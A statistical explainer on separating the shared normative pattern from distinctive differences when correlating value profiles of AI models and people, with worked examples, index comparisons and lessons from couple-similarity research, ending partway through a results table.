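# Separating shared patterns from distinctive differences when comparing the values of AI models

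## Value profiles and the average pattern most respondents share

A value profile is a set of scores for how much weight someone gives to each of several values, such as kindness, security or power. Psychologists collect these profiles from people, mostly with questionnaires. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, and compare the models' profiles with each other and with those of humans. They usually measure how similar two profiles are with a correlation, a number that reaches 1 when the profiles' highs and lows match perfectly.

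Correlations between value profiles tend to be high and are easy to misread. Most respondents, whether people or AI models, rate kindness above power, so two of them can look similar just because both follow this common pattern. The two models in this table are invented, but the averages are real and come from samples in 13 nations (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001, *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*).

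| Value | Average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.55 | 4.89 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.25 | 4.59 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.25 | 4.59 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.55 | 4.21 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.36 | 4.02 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 4.02 | 3.68 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.90 | 3.56 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.91 | 3.25 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.68 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.18 | 2.52 |

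Model A and Model B each differ from the average by 0.17 points on all ten values, always in opposite directions, so they are 0.34 points apart on every value. That gap is larger than the 0.26-point difference on security between the schoolteachers and college students in Schwartz and Bardi's data. Even so, the two models' profiles correlate at 0.90.

### How answers become a profile

The ten values in the table come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory is the most common starting point for studying people's values and appears in much of the work on models. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) defines benevolence as concern for the people one deals with often, and universalism as concern for all people and for nature. Power is control over people and resources, and achievement is success by society's standards. Self-direction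 is independent thought and action, stimulation is novelty and challenge, and hedonism is pleasure. Security is safety and stability, conformity is not upsetting others or breaking rules, and tradition is respect for the customs of one's culture or religion. Schwartz arranges the ten in a circle, with values that are easy to pursue together side by side and values that conflict, such as benevolence and power, far apart.

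His 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) consists of short descriptions of a person, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) describes using the same form with language models. To score the responses, the researcher averages the items for each value, then subtracts the respondent's average over all forty items, because some respondents give high ratings to everything. A model that averages 5.5 on the benevolence items and 4.5 overall gets a benevolence score of +1.0.

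A value profile can also come from a model's choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit as the basis for 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four actions that express different values. The researchers counted how often a model picked each value's action and subtracted 10%, the share each of the ten values would get from random picking. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios with only two options, both legitimate, and scores a model by the proportion of its answers that fall on one side.

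A more elaborate method starts from pairwise preferences. The researcher offers a model two outcomes at a time, records which it chooses, and looks for a set of utilities, or strengths of preference, that would produce those choices. Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) with a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². In the standard form, the probability of choosing x over y is

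P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. If the two means are as far apart as the combined spread under the square root, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities come close to the observed ones, and the fitted means then serve as the profile. The data requirements grow quickly. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers 144 scenarios, which make 10,296 pairs, and with ten queries per pair the study needed 102,960 calls to a model.

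These methods do not give interchangeable results. Huang and colleagues found that questionnaire profiles and scenario profiles correlated at only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gave the same situations to 35 configurations of open-weight models in several formats. Among the 17 configurations with complete data, the median rank correlation (a correlation between orderings) was 0.73 between ratings and forced choices, 0.43 between ratings and free text, and 0.04 between the PVQ-40 and free text. Fitted utilities have a similar problem. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports utilities that predicted new pairwise choices with over 85% accuracy in all 28 fits, but also a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. A value profile therefore depends on both the respondent and the instrument, so comparing two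 models only makes sense when both answered the same items in the same format.

### What a correlation responds to

Variance measures how far a set of scores spreads around its average. A respondent who scores 6, 4, 4 and 2 on benevolence, self-direction, achievement and power has an average of 4. The deviations from that average are +2, 0, 0 and −2, and their squares are 4, 0, 0 and 4. The variance is the average of the squares, which is 2. Its square root, about 1.4, is the standard deviation.

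A Pearson correlation, usually written r, compares the deviations of two respondents. For each value, the calculation multiplies one respondent's deviation by the other's. The product is positive when both are above their own average or both are below, and negative when one is above and the other below. r is the average of these products divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and it lies between −1 and +1.

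In 1953 Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser named three properties of a profile. *Person-Target Profiling* (2003), a set of workshop slides, gives their definitions. Elevation is the average of the scores. Scatter is the spread around that average, which they measured as the square root of the summed squared deviations. Shape is the pattern of highs and lows that remains once profiles have equal elevation and scatter. Each lower row here changes one property of the top row.

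| Profile | Benevolence | Self-direction | Achievement | Power | Elevation | Scatter | r with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | – |
| Lower elevation | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Smaller scatter | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Different shape | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 0 |

Pearson's r depends only on a profile's shape. The usual scoring of the PVQ-40 subtracts each respondent's own average, which changes only the profile's elevation. The resulting scores look already corrected, but the preference for kindness over power is part of the shape, so it still affects every correlation computed from them.

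Large deviations also count for more than small ones, because the calculation multiplies one respondent's deviations by the other's. In the 13-nation average, power is so far below the other values that it alone accounts for more than a third of the variance. If two respondents both put power last, that agreement alone can produce much of a high correlation between them.

Research on emotions has faced the same problem. In *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024) compared ways to measure how similar two people's emotions are, often using data from romantic partners. Most people report more happiness than anger, and in the group's preliminary work the Pearson correlation on raw ratings was high for all couples at all moments, so it could barely distinguish similar moments from dissimilar ones. To address this, they subtracted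 the average for each emotion rather than the average for each profile.

### Two meanings of "normative"

The normative profile is the average profile of a stated group of respondents, called the reference group. *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, a review of research on personality profiles, separates a person's profile into a normative component, the sample averages, and a distinctive component, the person's deviations from those averages. In the opening example, the distinctive profiles of Models A and B contain only +0.17 and −0.17. Wherever one model has +0.17, the other has −0.17, so the two profiles correlate at −1.

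"Normative" here means typical. In ethics, and in much writing about AI, the word concerns what ought to be. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) uses it that way when it contrasts normative prompts, which call for a decision about how to treat people, with descriptive ones, which call for a prediction. A model that follows the normative profile closely has typical values, which may or may not be good. For example, if every member of a reference group held the same prejudice, that prejudice would be part of the normative profile, and a respondent without it would be atypical.

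### The ranking that recurs across countries

The averages in the opening table come from a study by Schwartz and Bardi, the best-known evidence for a shared pattern in values. They used an older questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, on which people rate 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). They had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students from 54.

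In all three sets of averages, benevolence ranked first, self-direction and universalism came just below it, and power ranked last. The averages from the 13 national samples correlated at 0.98 with the teachers' averages and at 0.97 with the students'.

An average can hide disagreement, so Schwartz and Bardi also correlated each nation's profile with the average of the other nations, so that no nation could inflate its own correlation. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the national samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. Chile had the lowest correlation among the national samples, at 0.80. Across all the samples, 83% of correlations were at least 0.80.

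The main exceptions were the Black African samples. The value profiles of students from six African nations had an average correlation of 0.73 with the worldwide average, with Uganda lowest at 0.57. Respondents in these samples ranked conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Some of their data were unreliable, which probably explains part of the poor fit. But the African samples correlated strongly with one another, at 0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students, so they seem to have their own normative profile.

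Schwartz and Bardi argued that a group's priorities are hard to interpret without this baseline, and their American students show why. The students ranked benevolence first and power last, as nearly everybody does. Their rating of benevolence was only 0.11 above the student norm, but their rating of power was 0.7 standard deviations above it, and their rating of universalism was 1.7 standard deviations below it. Someone who read only the ranking would miss that these students care rather more about power than other students do.

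These figures are all national averages, in which individual differences largely cancel out. Individuals agree with each other much less. Among the 47 people whose answers Huang and colleagues analysed, correlations between pairs ran from −0.79 to 0.98. Individual profiles do still cluster. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) collected profiles from 959 Americans and found so many of them similar that it used the 152 most divergent for its experiments.

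In this respect, AI models look more like nations than individual people. On the PVQ-40, Huang and colleagues found that the average profile of ten models correlated at 0.91 with the average of their human participants, and most pairs of models correlated above 0.85. The pattern also appears outside questionnaires. Power came last in both the forced choices and the free text that Chetvergov and colleagues studied. *Lessons Without Borders* (2026), a study of the morals that people and models draw from stories, reports a ranking of values similar to the cross-cultural one. It also cites earlier findings that cultures differ most in how strongly they endorse the less popular values, such as power.

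### Why respondents share a pattern

Schwartz and Bardi's tentative explanation is that societies teach the values they need to function. Groups depend on cooperation among people who live close together, so parents and teachers encourage benevolence early and often. Groups also need people who will work and solve problems without constant supervision, which favours self-direction. The pursuit of power often harms others and disrupts cooperation, so societies do little to encourage it, though none can suppress self-interest entirely. If this is right, the shared pattern reflects real human priorities, and a language model could pick it up from the text people write.

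The shared pattern could also come from the wording of the items. Being helpful sounds better than being in charge, and respondents may be rating how good an item sounds. Schwartz and Bardi reply that people with a stronger tendency to present themselves favourably do not consistently give higher ratings to the popular values. But if attractive wording raised everyone's rating of an item by the same amount, a comparison between people would not detect it. Language models have the knowledge to answer this way. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the social desirability of English trait adjectives, their ratings closely tracked those of large human samples.

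AI models also have sources of similarity that people lack. Developers train them on overlapping text, then train most of them further to be helpful and harmless assistants. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) lists learned language, instruction tuning, safety constraints and prompt framing among the factors that may influence a model's questionnaire score. It is unclear how much the assistant training contributes. Chetvergov and colleagues compared models from 13 families before and after this training. No difference remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests, but the versions without assistant training often failed to answer in a usable format, and the researchers drew no conclusion about the training's effect on values.

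A correlation of 0.9 is not enough to tell which of these causes produced it. Subtracting the normative profile removes their common effect without identifying the cause. Most models still show some distinctive pattern after the subtraction, since *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* also reports that answers are stable enough across repeated administrations to identify the model that gave them.

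## Splitting raw agreement into shared and distinctive parts

Subtracting the normative profile from each of two profiles and correlating what remains gives their distinctive similarity, which can be compared with the raw correlation. Furr (2008) argued in *A Framework for Profile Similarity* that researchers need to look at similarity alongside normativeness and distinctiveness. For a pair of AI models, this gives four numbers: their raw similarity, the normativeness of each model, and their distinctive similarity.

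### Five values worked in full

The two models in this table are invented, like those in the opening example. The table has only five values, so the arithmetic is easy to check by hand. The norm stands for the average of a large reference group.

| Value | Norm | Model A | Model B | A minus norm | B minus norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Self-direction | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
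| Security | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Power | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The raw similarity, r, is calculated from each model's deviations from its own average, which is 3 for both. Model A's deviations are 2.5, 0.5, 0, −1.5 and −1.5, and Model B's are 1.5, 1.5, 0, −0.5 and −2.5. Multiplying them value by value gives 3.75, 0.75, 0, 0.75 and 3.75, which add up to 9 and average 1.8. Each model has a variance of 2.2, so r is 1.8 / 2.2, or 0.82. Benevolence and power, the two ends of the norm, account for 7.5 of the 9.

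Normativeness is the same calculation with the norm in place of the other model. It is 0.95 for both A and B, so both are very typical.

The distinctive profiles, in the last two columns, are exact opposites, so the distinctive similarity is −1.

In this example, A and B happen to average out to the norm. If a researcher had computed the norm from these two models alone, their distinctive profiles would have been exact opposites regardless of their answers.

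RDocumentation's *Profile.norm* describes a function in the statistics language R that carries out these steps, largely following Furr. It measures normativeness by correlating each respondent's profile with the average of all the other respondents. For distinctiveness, it predicts the profile from the average by regression and uses the residuals, the part left over after the prediction. The table above uses plain subtraction instead.

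Measuring shared and distinctive agreement separately is useful because the two can move in opposite directions. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Biesanz and Human asked participants to rate the personalities of people they saw in videos. Some participants were also told to form the most accurate impression they could. Their ratings followed the average person's profile less closely but agreed better with the distinctive parts of each person's self-description. A raw correlation combines these two changes, which could have cancelled out.

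### How the parts add up

The four numbers fit together in a simple way. Any score is a sum of four parts:

score = m + a + b + d

The grand mean m is the average of every score in the reference group. The item average a is how far the group's average for one item lies above or below m. The respondent's level b is how far that respondent's average lies above or below m. The distinctive deviation d is what remains of the score after subtracting the other three parts. For example, Model A's benevolence score of 5.5 is 3 + 2 + 0 + 0.5. The a values sum to zero across the items, and so do each respondent's d values.

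The top half of a correlation is the covariance, the average product of two respondents' deviations from their own averages. Model A's own average is m + bA, so subtracting it from A's scores leaves a + dA. Model B's deviations are a + dB. Multiplying the two and averaging over the items gives

cov(A, B) = S + cov(a, dA) + cov(a, dB) + cov(dA, dB)

where S is the average of a², which is the variance of the normative profile. S is present for every pair of respondents, however different they are. The next two terms are positive if a model's deviations follow the norm and negative if they run against it. Only the last term concerns what the two models share beyond the norm.

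In the simplest case the deviations are unrelated to the norm, so the two middle terms are zero, and both distinctive profiles have the same variance, D. The last term is then qD, where q is the distinctive similarity. Each raw profile has a variance of S + D, so

raw r = (S + qD) / (S + D)

The five-value example fits this case, with S = 2, D = 0.2 and q = −1, which again gives 1.8 / 2.2. This table shows the raw correlation for other sizes of norm.

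| Variance of the norm (S) | Variance of each distinctive profile (D) | Raw r if q = −1 | Raw r if q = 0 | Raw r if q = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

When S is 9 and D is 1, the raw correlation can range only from 0.80, if the two models' distinctive profiles are perfectly opposed, to 1.00, if they agree perfectly. The range is even narrower in the ten-value example that opened the discussion, where S is about 0.56 and D is about 0.03. The two models in that example correlated at 0.90, the lowest correlation possible with distinctive profiles of that size that are unrelated to the norm.

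The natural baseline for a raw correlation is the value in the q = 0 column, not zero, because that value is the raw correlation of two respondents who share only the norm. If S is 9 and D is 1, the baseline is 0.9. A pair of models at 0.88 and a pair at 0.93 then look about equally similar, but their distinctive similarities are −0.2 and +0.3. Each 0.01 of raw correlation corresponds to 0.1 of distinctive similarity here, so errors in the raw correlation also become ten times as large.

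Real models will rarely have distinctive profiles of equal variance. Suppose S is still 9 and two models have distinctive profiles of identical shape, but one model's deviations are four times as large as the other's, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Their distinctive similarity is +1, but their raw correlation is 0.91. Two models with unrelated distinctive profiles, each with a variance of 1, would have a raw correlation of 0.90. So even when the norm is the same, a raw correlation of about 0.9 can occur whether the distinctive profiles match perfectly or are unrelated.

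Published papers often give correlations without the variances. If a paper reports how closely each model follows the norm, those figures are enough to work out a range. Writing nA and nB for the two normativeness correlations,

raw r = nA × nB + q × √(1 − nA²) × √(1 − nB²)

This is exact when the researcher removes the norm by regression, and subtraction gives the same q in the simple case above. In Schwartz and Bardi's national samples, the mean correlation with the worldwide average was 0.92. Two nations that each correlate with it at that level would correlate with each other at about 0.85 if their distinctive profiles were unrelated. Their correlation could range from 0.69 to 1.

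### When deviations run against the norm

The two middle terms of the covariance are often not zero. An example in *A More Complete Picture of Personality* shows their effect, although the paper uses it only to explain the three kinds of profile. On scales from 0 to 9, a fictional man called Tim scores 5 for laziness, 7 for self-assurance and 7 for friendliness, while the average person scores 3, 6 and 8. Tim's distinctive profile is therefore +2, +1 and −1.

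Tim's raw profile correlates at 0.92 with the average person's, so he looks typical. But his distinctive profile correlates at −0.95 with the average person's profile, because although he is more friendly than lazy, as most people are, the gap is only two points for him and five for the average person. Three traits are too few for a stable correlation, and a real study would use many more, but the effect does not depend on the number of traits. Anyone with a smaller than average gap between their ratings of popular and unpopular items will have a distinctive profile that correlates negatively with the average profile.

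Subtracting the norm can make two models' distinctive profiles correlate positively even if the models have no particular value in common. Suppose both models give cautious, middling ratings to everything, and so rate benevolence and power closer together than usual. After subtraction, both have negative deviations on benevolence and positive ones on power. Whether to count the resulting correlation as a real similarity depends on the research question. A researcher who does not want to count it can regress out the norm instead.

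### Centring profiles and centring items

To centre scores is to subtract an average from them. Researchers subtract several different averages, and the four-part sum shows what each choice removes.

| Subtract | What it removes | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | m + a + b + d |
| The grand mean, from every score | m | a + b + d |
| Each respondent's own average | m + b | a + d |
| The group's average for each item | m + a | b + d |
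| Both of the last two, then add m back | m + a + b | d |

Only the last two rows lack a, the shared shape. The usual scoring of Schwartz's questionnaires subtracts each respondent's own average, which leaves a in place. In the five-value example, both models average 3, so this lowers every score by 3 and the correlation stays at 0.82. Subtracting the norm instead changes the correlation to −1.

Now suppose that Model B rates everything one point higher, so that its profile becomes 5.5, 5.5, 4, 3.5 and 1.5. Centring each profile on its own average removes the extra point, but centring each item on the group average leaves it in. B's distinctive profile then becomes +0.5, +1.5, +1, +1.5 and +0.5, which is positive throughout, as if the five values all mattered more to B than to most models. The Pearson correlation with A's distinctive profile is still −1, but other indices change, so researchers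 who use them should usually centre both ways.

"Grand-mean centring" can refer to two different procedures. In the R function that RDocumentation describes, "grand" centring subtracts a single mean, taken over all the data, which leaves the shared pattern in place. Carlier and colleagues write that they grand-mean centred their cross-cultural emotion ratings to eliminate stereotyped responses common to all cultures, which requires subtracting a separate mean for each emotion. If a methods section mentions only "grand-mean centring", readers can't tell whether the shared pattern was removed.

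Carlier and colleagues also used a stronger correction for couples who had rated their emotions many times. They subtracted each person's average for an emotion from each of that person's ratings of it. The result shows how a person felt at one moment compared with how they usually feel, which suited a study of moment-to-moment similarity. A researcher could do the same with AI models by asking each model the same items in many situations and subtracting the model's own average for each item. This would help show whether two models shift in the same way when the situation changes. It would be a mistake when comparing the models' lasting values, because subtracting the averages removes those values from the data.

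Researchers still routinely subtract item averages. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, a 2025 study of how partners manage their emotions, subtracted the average for each strategy from each person's score, using separate averages for men and women, before correlating the partners' profiles.

Some researchers also divide each item by its standard deviation in the group. Allik, Borkenau and colleagues (2015) did this in *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, using questionnaires that 4,115 people in four countries had filled in about themselves and that someone who knew them well had filled in about them. Dividing gives every trait a similar influence on the distinctive correlation, which would otherwise give the most weight to the traits on which people differ most.

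Dividing by the standard deviation can let a trivial difference on one item dominate a comparison of AI models. If nearly all models give benevolence the top rating, the standard deviation for that item will be tiny. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for benevolence and 1 for power, a model that is 0.2 below the average on both gets standardised scores of −2 for benevolence and −0.2 for power. Centring without dividing avoids this problem but lets the items with the widest spread dominate, so it is worth running the analysis both ways.

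### Comparing profiles and comparing items

Removing the norm also settles an old puzzle about two ways of measuring agreement. Psychologists measure profile agreement by correlating one person's self-description with a friend's description of them across all traits. They measure trait agreement by correlating self-ratings with friends' ratings on a single trait across all the people. Allik and colleagues note that both usually average around 0.40, with profile agreement slightly higher, and that many psychologists thought the two carried different information.

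They showed that average profile agreement and average trait agreement are identical once every trait and every person has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Both are then averages of the same products, each of which is one person's standardised self-rating on one trait multiplied by the friend's rating. Profile agreement averages the products person by person and trait agreement averages them trait by trait, which doesn't change the overall average.

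The same holds for models that researchers have measured twice, for instance with a questionnaire and with scenarios. After standardising in both directions, the match between each model's two profiles is, on average, the same as the match between the two orderings of the models on each value. In raw profiles, the two can differ. Every model's questionnaire and scenario profiles could correlate highly just because both place benevolence above power, even if differences between models on one instrument didn't predict differences on the other.

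A profile correlation also hides which items produce it. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* compares it to an omnibus test, one that can show that two partners are similar overall but not on which traits. Allik and colleagues use a formula by Jens Asendorpf to split a correlation into contributions. Each contribution is

1 − (zA − zB)² / 2

where zA and zB are the two standardised scores, and the contributions average to r. In the five-value example, the contributions to the distinctive similarity are −1.5 for every value except security, which contributes +1. The opposition between the models is therefore spread evenly over four values. The +1 needs care, however. Both models are exactly average on security, and the formula rewards that as much as it would reward two models that were both far above average by the same amount.

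### Four indices compared

A different index of similarity will not necessarily solve the problem of the norm. Three alternatives to Pearson's r are common.

Cosine similarity multiplies the two profiles' scores on each value, adds up the products, and divides the total by the lengths of both profiles. A profile's length is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. Pearson correlation uses the same formula but first subtracts each profile's average from its scores.

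Euclidean distance squares the difference between the two respondents on each value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. A distance of zero means the profiles are identical, and there is no fixed upper limit.

The double-entry intraclass correlation is an ordinary correlation computed after listing every pair of scores twice, once as A then B and once as B then A. This gives the two columns the same mean and spread, so differences in elevation or scatter between A and B lower the result, whereas Pearson's r ignores them.

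This table applies all four to Model A and several versions of Model B.

| Comparison | Pearson | Cosine | Double-entry | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 2.0 |
| A with B, every score one point higher | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 3.0 |
| A with B, deviations from its average halved | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 2.2 |
| Distinctive profiles of A and B | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 2.0 |

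Pearson's r is the same in the first three rows because subtracting the averages removes elevation and dividing by the standard deviations removes scatter. Budescu (1980) explains these effects in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, where he calls elevation "level".

Cosine similarity gives the highest figures for the raw profiles. All the ratings are positive, so the average rating acts as a second shared component on top of the norm. In the simple case the formula becomes (M² + S + qD) / (M² + S + D), where M is the average rating of both profiles. If M is 3, this adds 9 to both the numerator and the denominator. The result therefore depends on where the scale starts. If the researcher subtracted 3 from every score to center the norm on 0, the cosine would fall from 0.96 to 0.82, although no model had changed its answers.

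Carlier and colleagues place cosine similarity in a group of measures that mostly reflect shape, with some adjustment for elevation and scatter. They advise against using that group for data with negative values, which distinctive profiles nearly always contain. This can matter, as with the version of Model B that has an extra point on everything. After item centring alone, the cosine of the two distinctive profiles is −0.41, because B's higher level hides much of the opposition. Also centring each distinctive profile on its own average brings the cosine back to −1 and makes it identical to the Pearson correlation.

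Unlike the other measures, Euclidean distance is the same in the first and last rows of the table, because subtracting the same norm from two profiles does not change the difference between them. The shared pattern therefore does not inflate distance as it does correlation. But distance does not show whether two models depart from the norm in the same direction. Two models close to the norm will be close to each other even if their small deviations are opposite, and two models with the same distinctive pattern can be far apart if that pattern is much stronger in one of them.

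A distance also mixes all three properties of a profile. Divided by the number of values, the squared distance equals

(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × sA × sB × (1 − r)

where sA and sB are the standard deviations. The three terms correspond to elevation, scatter and shape. For A and B the first two are zero, and the third is 2 × 2.2 × 0.18, or 0.8. Reporting the terms separately shows whether a large distance comes from different priorities or just from one model's habit of giving higher ratings.

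Budescu sees it as a weakness that distances have no upper limit, since this makes them hard to interpret and compare. One of his remedies is to divide each distance by the largest one the scale allows. If the scale in the example runs from 0 to 6, two profiles of five values can be at most 13.4 apart, so the distance between A and B is 15% of the maximum.

The double-entry correlation is useful when elevation and scatter matter, for example when a developer wants a new model to give the same ratings as an old one and not just the same ranking. Like Pearson's r, it does not remove the norm. The documentation for *iccde*, a software package that computes the correlation, recommends standardising each score first if the profile combines scores from several personality scales.

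Carlier and colleagues started with 88 such measures, dropped duplicates and those that often failed to produce a usable number, and applied the remaining 43 to five sets of emotion ratings. They then grouped the measures by how similarly they ranked the same pairs of profiles. Distances formed one stable cluster, and product-based measures such as cosine formed another. The groupings were less consistent across data sets when the researchers did not centre the ratings.

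Pearson's r and the double-entry correlation behaved like cosine similarity in three data sets, all from couples, but not in the two cross-cultural ones. The researchers concluded that Pearson's r is too sensitive to quirks of the data and recommended more robust correlations such as Spearman's, which uses only the rank order of the scores.

That is a good reason to check a Pearson result, but a weaker reason to abandon it. The split into S, D and q works because a covariance is an average of products, and ranks can't be split in the same way. Ranking also doesn't remove the norm. In the five-value example, the Spearman correlation between the raw profiles is 0.95, higher than Pearson's 0.82, because neither model reverses the norm's order for any pair of values and each has only one tie. On the distinctive profiles, both correlations are −1.

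Carlier and colleagues also suggest that researchers with no firm expectations choose very different measures and see whether the conclusions change. For AI models, Pearson and Spearman correlations between the distinctive profiles, plus the average absolute difference between the scores, would cover most of what the four indices can show. For A and B, these are −1, −1 and 0.8 points. Only the average difference shows how far apart the models are, since two distinctive profiles can correlate at −1 whether the gap is 0.8 points or 0.01 points.

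## What the shared pattern did to findings about human similarity

Psychologists have long asked whether people do better with others who resemble them, and raw similarity has often appeared to correlate with good outcomes. Wood and Furr (2015), in *The Correlates of Similarity Estimates Are Often Misleadingly Positive*, argued that many of these results come from a flaw in the usual indices, which they called the normative-desirability confound. A confound is a third factor that makes two things look related when neither affects the other. This one affects research on couples, on how stable one person's personality is, and on how well two descriptions of the same person agree.

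The third factor is how favourably people describe themselves and each other. Most people call themselves and their acquaintances friendly and not lazy, so the typical personality profile is also flattering. Two people who both match it closely will have high raw similarity and flattering profiles. If pleasant people have happier relationships, raw similarity will predict relationship happiness even if resemblance has no effect on it.

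In this invented example, the partners in each couple have unrelated distinctive profiles, so by the formula given earlier, their raw similarity is the product of their two normativeness correlations. Satisfaction is ten times the average of those two correlations, so it depends only on how typical the partners are.

| Couple | Normativeness of partner 1 | Normativeness of partner 2 | Raw similarity | Distinctive similarity | Satisfaction |
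|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 4 |

Across the five couples, raw similarity correlates with satisfaction at 0.99. A researcher who saw only these two measures might advise people to look for a partner like themselves, when the better advice would be to look for someone pleasant. Similarity and pleasantness, as explanations, make different predictions about couples who share unflattering traits. If similarity itself helps, two irritable partners should be happier than their irritability alone would predict.

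### Liking makes descriptions more typical

The outcome can also influence the profiles. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* reviews evidence that people with higher self-esteem give more typical descriptions of themselves, and that people give more typical descriptions of those they like more. Satisfaction with a marriage may therefore lead a spouse to describe both partners flatteringly, which raises their raw similarity.

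In a 2013 experiment that the review describes, people gave favourable and very similar profiles to those they liked, but their profiles of those they disliked were closer to neutral and varied more. One proposed explanation is that there are more ways to fall short of an ideal than to meet it. Whatever the reason, high raw similarity is partly a sign that two descriptions are both positive.

### Similarity effects after correction

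Wood and Furr demonstrated the confound with a variety of personality inventories and similarity indices. Earlier research on couples had found a related problem. Some traits, such as emotional stability, are associated with relationship satisfaction whoever the partner is. When researchers control for each partner's own traits, the apparent effect of similarity usually shrinks and sometimes disappears. *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* (Brandstätter, Brandstätter and Pelka, 2018) cites ten publications on this point.

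A more recent review of long-term couples also found that whether similarity is linked to satisfaction depends on the method. According to PsyPost's *Similarity in long‑term romantic couples probably matters less than we think*, studies that asked people how similar they felt to their partner were much more likely to find a link than studies that used more complex statistics. But many of the studies that found no link were too small to detect anything but a large effect, so similarity may still have a modest benefit.

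*Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* studied 254 American couples, 118 dating and 136 married. Each person rated how much they used eight strategies, such as distraction and hiding their expression, to manage positive emotions and then negative ones. The researchers removed the norm by subtracting separate averages for men and women before correlating the partners' profiles.

Separate averages matter if men and women differ in general. Suppose women average 5.5 for talking about their feelings and men average 4.9. With a pooled average of 5.2, a typical woman is 0.3 above average and a typical man is 0.3 below it, so they look like opposites. With separate averages, both are at zero. Using separate averages also changes the question, because each partner is now compared with others of the same gender.

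The couples' distinctive similarity averaged close to zero, at −0.02 for positive emotions and −0.04 for negative ones. It had no detectable link with life satisfaction, stress, social support or investment in the relationship. The researchers also looked for links strategy by strategy, using the squared difference between partners and the product of their standardised scores, and again found none. All the analyses controlled for how much each partner used the strategies.

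The profile correlations were probably too noisy to provide strong evidence against a similarity effect. The researchers applied Fisher's transformation, which stretches the ends of the correlation scale. Correlations between unrelated eight-item profiles should then have a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45, and the observed figures were 0.46 and 0.48. Chance alone could account for nearly all the variation between couples, which leaves little real variation that could predict anything. The items were also weak measures. Among the dating couples, a strategy's general rating correlated at only 0.18 to 0.43 with a report two weeks later about the past week.

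This study also had little shared pattern to remove. The published means and standard deviations imply a baseline raw correlation of about 0.2 or somewhat more for positive emotions, and close to zero for negative emotions, because people used all eight strategies for those about equally. The shared pattern is a far more serious confound for values, where nearly everyone puts benevolence well above power.

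### Controlling for positivity instead

Brandstätter and colleagues kept the raw profiles and controlled for how positive they were. Their participants rated themselves on 32 pairs of adjectives, such as "well-balanced" and "irritable", with a nine-point scale between the two. The distance between two people was the average absolute difference between their ratings. Positivity was the number of ratings a person placed on the two outermost points at either end of the scale. These extreme ratings were nearly always at the flattering end.

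The results below come from five studies and are standardised coefficients. Each coefficient is the change in satisfaction, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in distance when positivity is held constant.

| Study | Sample | Coefficients for distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 couples, mostly students | −0.71 for women, −0.77 for men |
| 2 | 66 unmarried couples | −0.61 for women, −0.53 for men |
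| 3 | The same 66 couples, using ratings of the partner, over a year | −0.50 and −0.65 for initial satisfaction; no significant effect on change |
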